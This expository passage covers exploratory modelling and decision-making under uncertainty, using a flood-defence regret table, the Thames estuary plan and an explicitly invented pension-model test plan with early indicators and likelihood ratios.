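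Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, argued that if no one can show that any model is the true one, analysts should run many plausible models and look for conclusions that hold in all of them. The result is an argument that readers can inspect, with model runs supplying some of the steps. Small models suit this better than one huge model, because analysts can understand and vary them. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) proposes validating the research strategy, meaning which models the analysts included, how they sampled the cases and how they reasoned from them.

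This leads to planning for decisions that work reasonably well across many futures. A planner can measure a policy's regret, which is how much more it costs in a given future than the best policy for that future would have. Suppose a city is choosing flood defences, with costs in millions that include flood damage.

| Policy | Sea rises 30 cm | Sea rises 1 m | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 50 | 1,000 | 600 |
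| High wall now | 400 | 400 | 350 |
| Low wall that can be raised | 200 | 450 | 150 |

The low wall is not the best choice in either future, but it never turns out badly, and the city can choose it without knowing how likely each future is. England's Environment Agency plans the Thames estuary's flood defences in a similar way. It keeps several options open, tracks indicators such as sea level and reviews the plan regularly. After the first ten-year review, in 2023, it brought the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward from 2065 to 2050.

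The result still depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add a two-metre rise in which the high wall costs 500, while the low wall fails even after being raised and costs 2,000. The low wall's largest regret becomes 1,500, and the high wall becomes the best choice. To decide whether to include that future, the analysts have to judge whether a two-metre rise is plausible, which is itself a forecast.

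A team that expects its model to fail a test can call the model exploratory, then publish a graph that officials will read as a forecast. Stark (2022), in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, writes that many widely used models are "an elaborate means of making up numbers" that people then take seriously. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, point out that planners often have to work with models whose validity is uncertain. A ministry could label such a model "for exploration only", which helps if it prevents other uses but may also make an untested model look officially approved.

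A funder can guard against this by asking for evidence that each claim is untestable. A model may have no testable claims about 2076 but several about 2031. The exploratory argument should also be open to refutation. For example, a critic can refute the claim that "the low wall is the safest choice in every plausible future" by finding one plausible future where another choice is safer.

### A test plan for an invented country

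The figures in the example plan below are all invented. The pensions ministry of a country of 10 million people has paid €2 million for a thirty-year model. In 2027 the country has 2 million pensioners, 5 million workers and an average pension worth a quarter of a worker's output, so pensions cost 10 per cent of national income (2 ÷ 5 × 0.25).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Decide in 2033 whether to raise the pension age from 65 to 67, which would save about 2 points of national income by 2057. Not for yearly budgets |
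| Main claim | Under present law, 2.9 million pensioners and 4.8 million workers in 2057, so pensions cost 15.1% of national income (80% range 13.5–16.7%) |
| Rival scenario | People retire later without a new law: 2.6 million pensioners, 5.1 million workers, cost 12.7% |
| Frozen copy | Version 1.0, with all inputs and output, in a public archive by 1 March 2027. An outsider must reproduce the main results to within 1% before the last payment |
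| Benchmark | The cost keeps rising by 0.1 points a year: 10.5% in 2032, 13% in 2057 |
| Held-back data | Fit to 1980–2016, test on 2017–2026. The model must have a smaller average error than the 2007–2016 trend |
| Early indicator | Share of people aged 60–64 in work, average of 2031 and 2032. Main claim 55% (80% range 52–58%), rival 62% (59–65%) |
| Result that counts against the main claim | An indicator of 60% or more |
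| Conditions | No change in pension law before 2033. If the law changes, testers rerun version 1.0 with the new law and nothing else altered |
| Testers | A university team chosen by the national audit office, with one member named by the trade unions, which oppose the reform |
| Reviews | June 2030, March 2033 and March 2038. Approval lapses unless the testers renew it |
| Withdrawal | The head of the audit office decides. The ministry then uses the benchmark |
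| Cost | Archiving and registration €30,000, testers €250,000, three reviews €120,000: €400,000, or 20% of the model's price |

The cost of pensions in 2032 would be a poor early test, because the two scenarios differ by only about 0.3 points that year, less than an ordinary recession can add. The employment rate of people in their early sixties would be a better one, because the scenarios differ by seven points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the stated ranges imply a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for that rate. A result of 61 per cent would then be about 24 times as likely under the rival scenario as under the main claim, and a result of 57 per cent would be about seven times as likely under the main claim as under the rival scenario.

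A result of 58.5 per cent would be equally likely under both. In that case the ministry could adopt a rule that raises the pension age only if employment among people in their early sixties stays below a stated level, and check it again in 2038.
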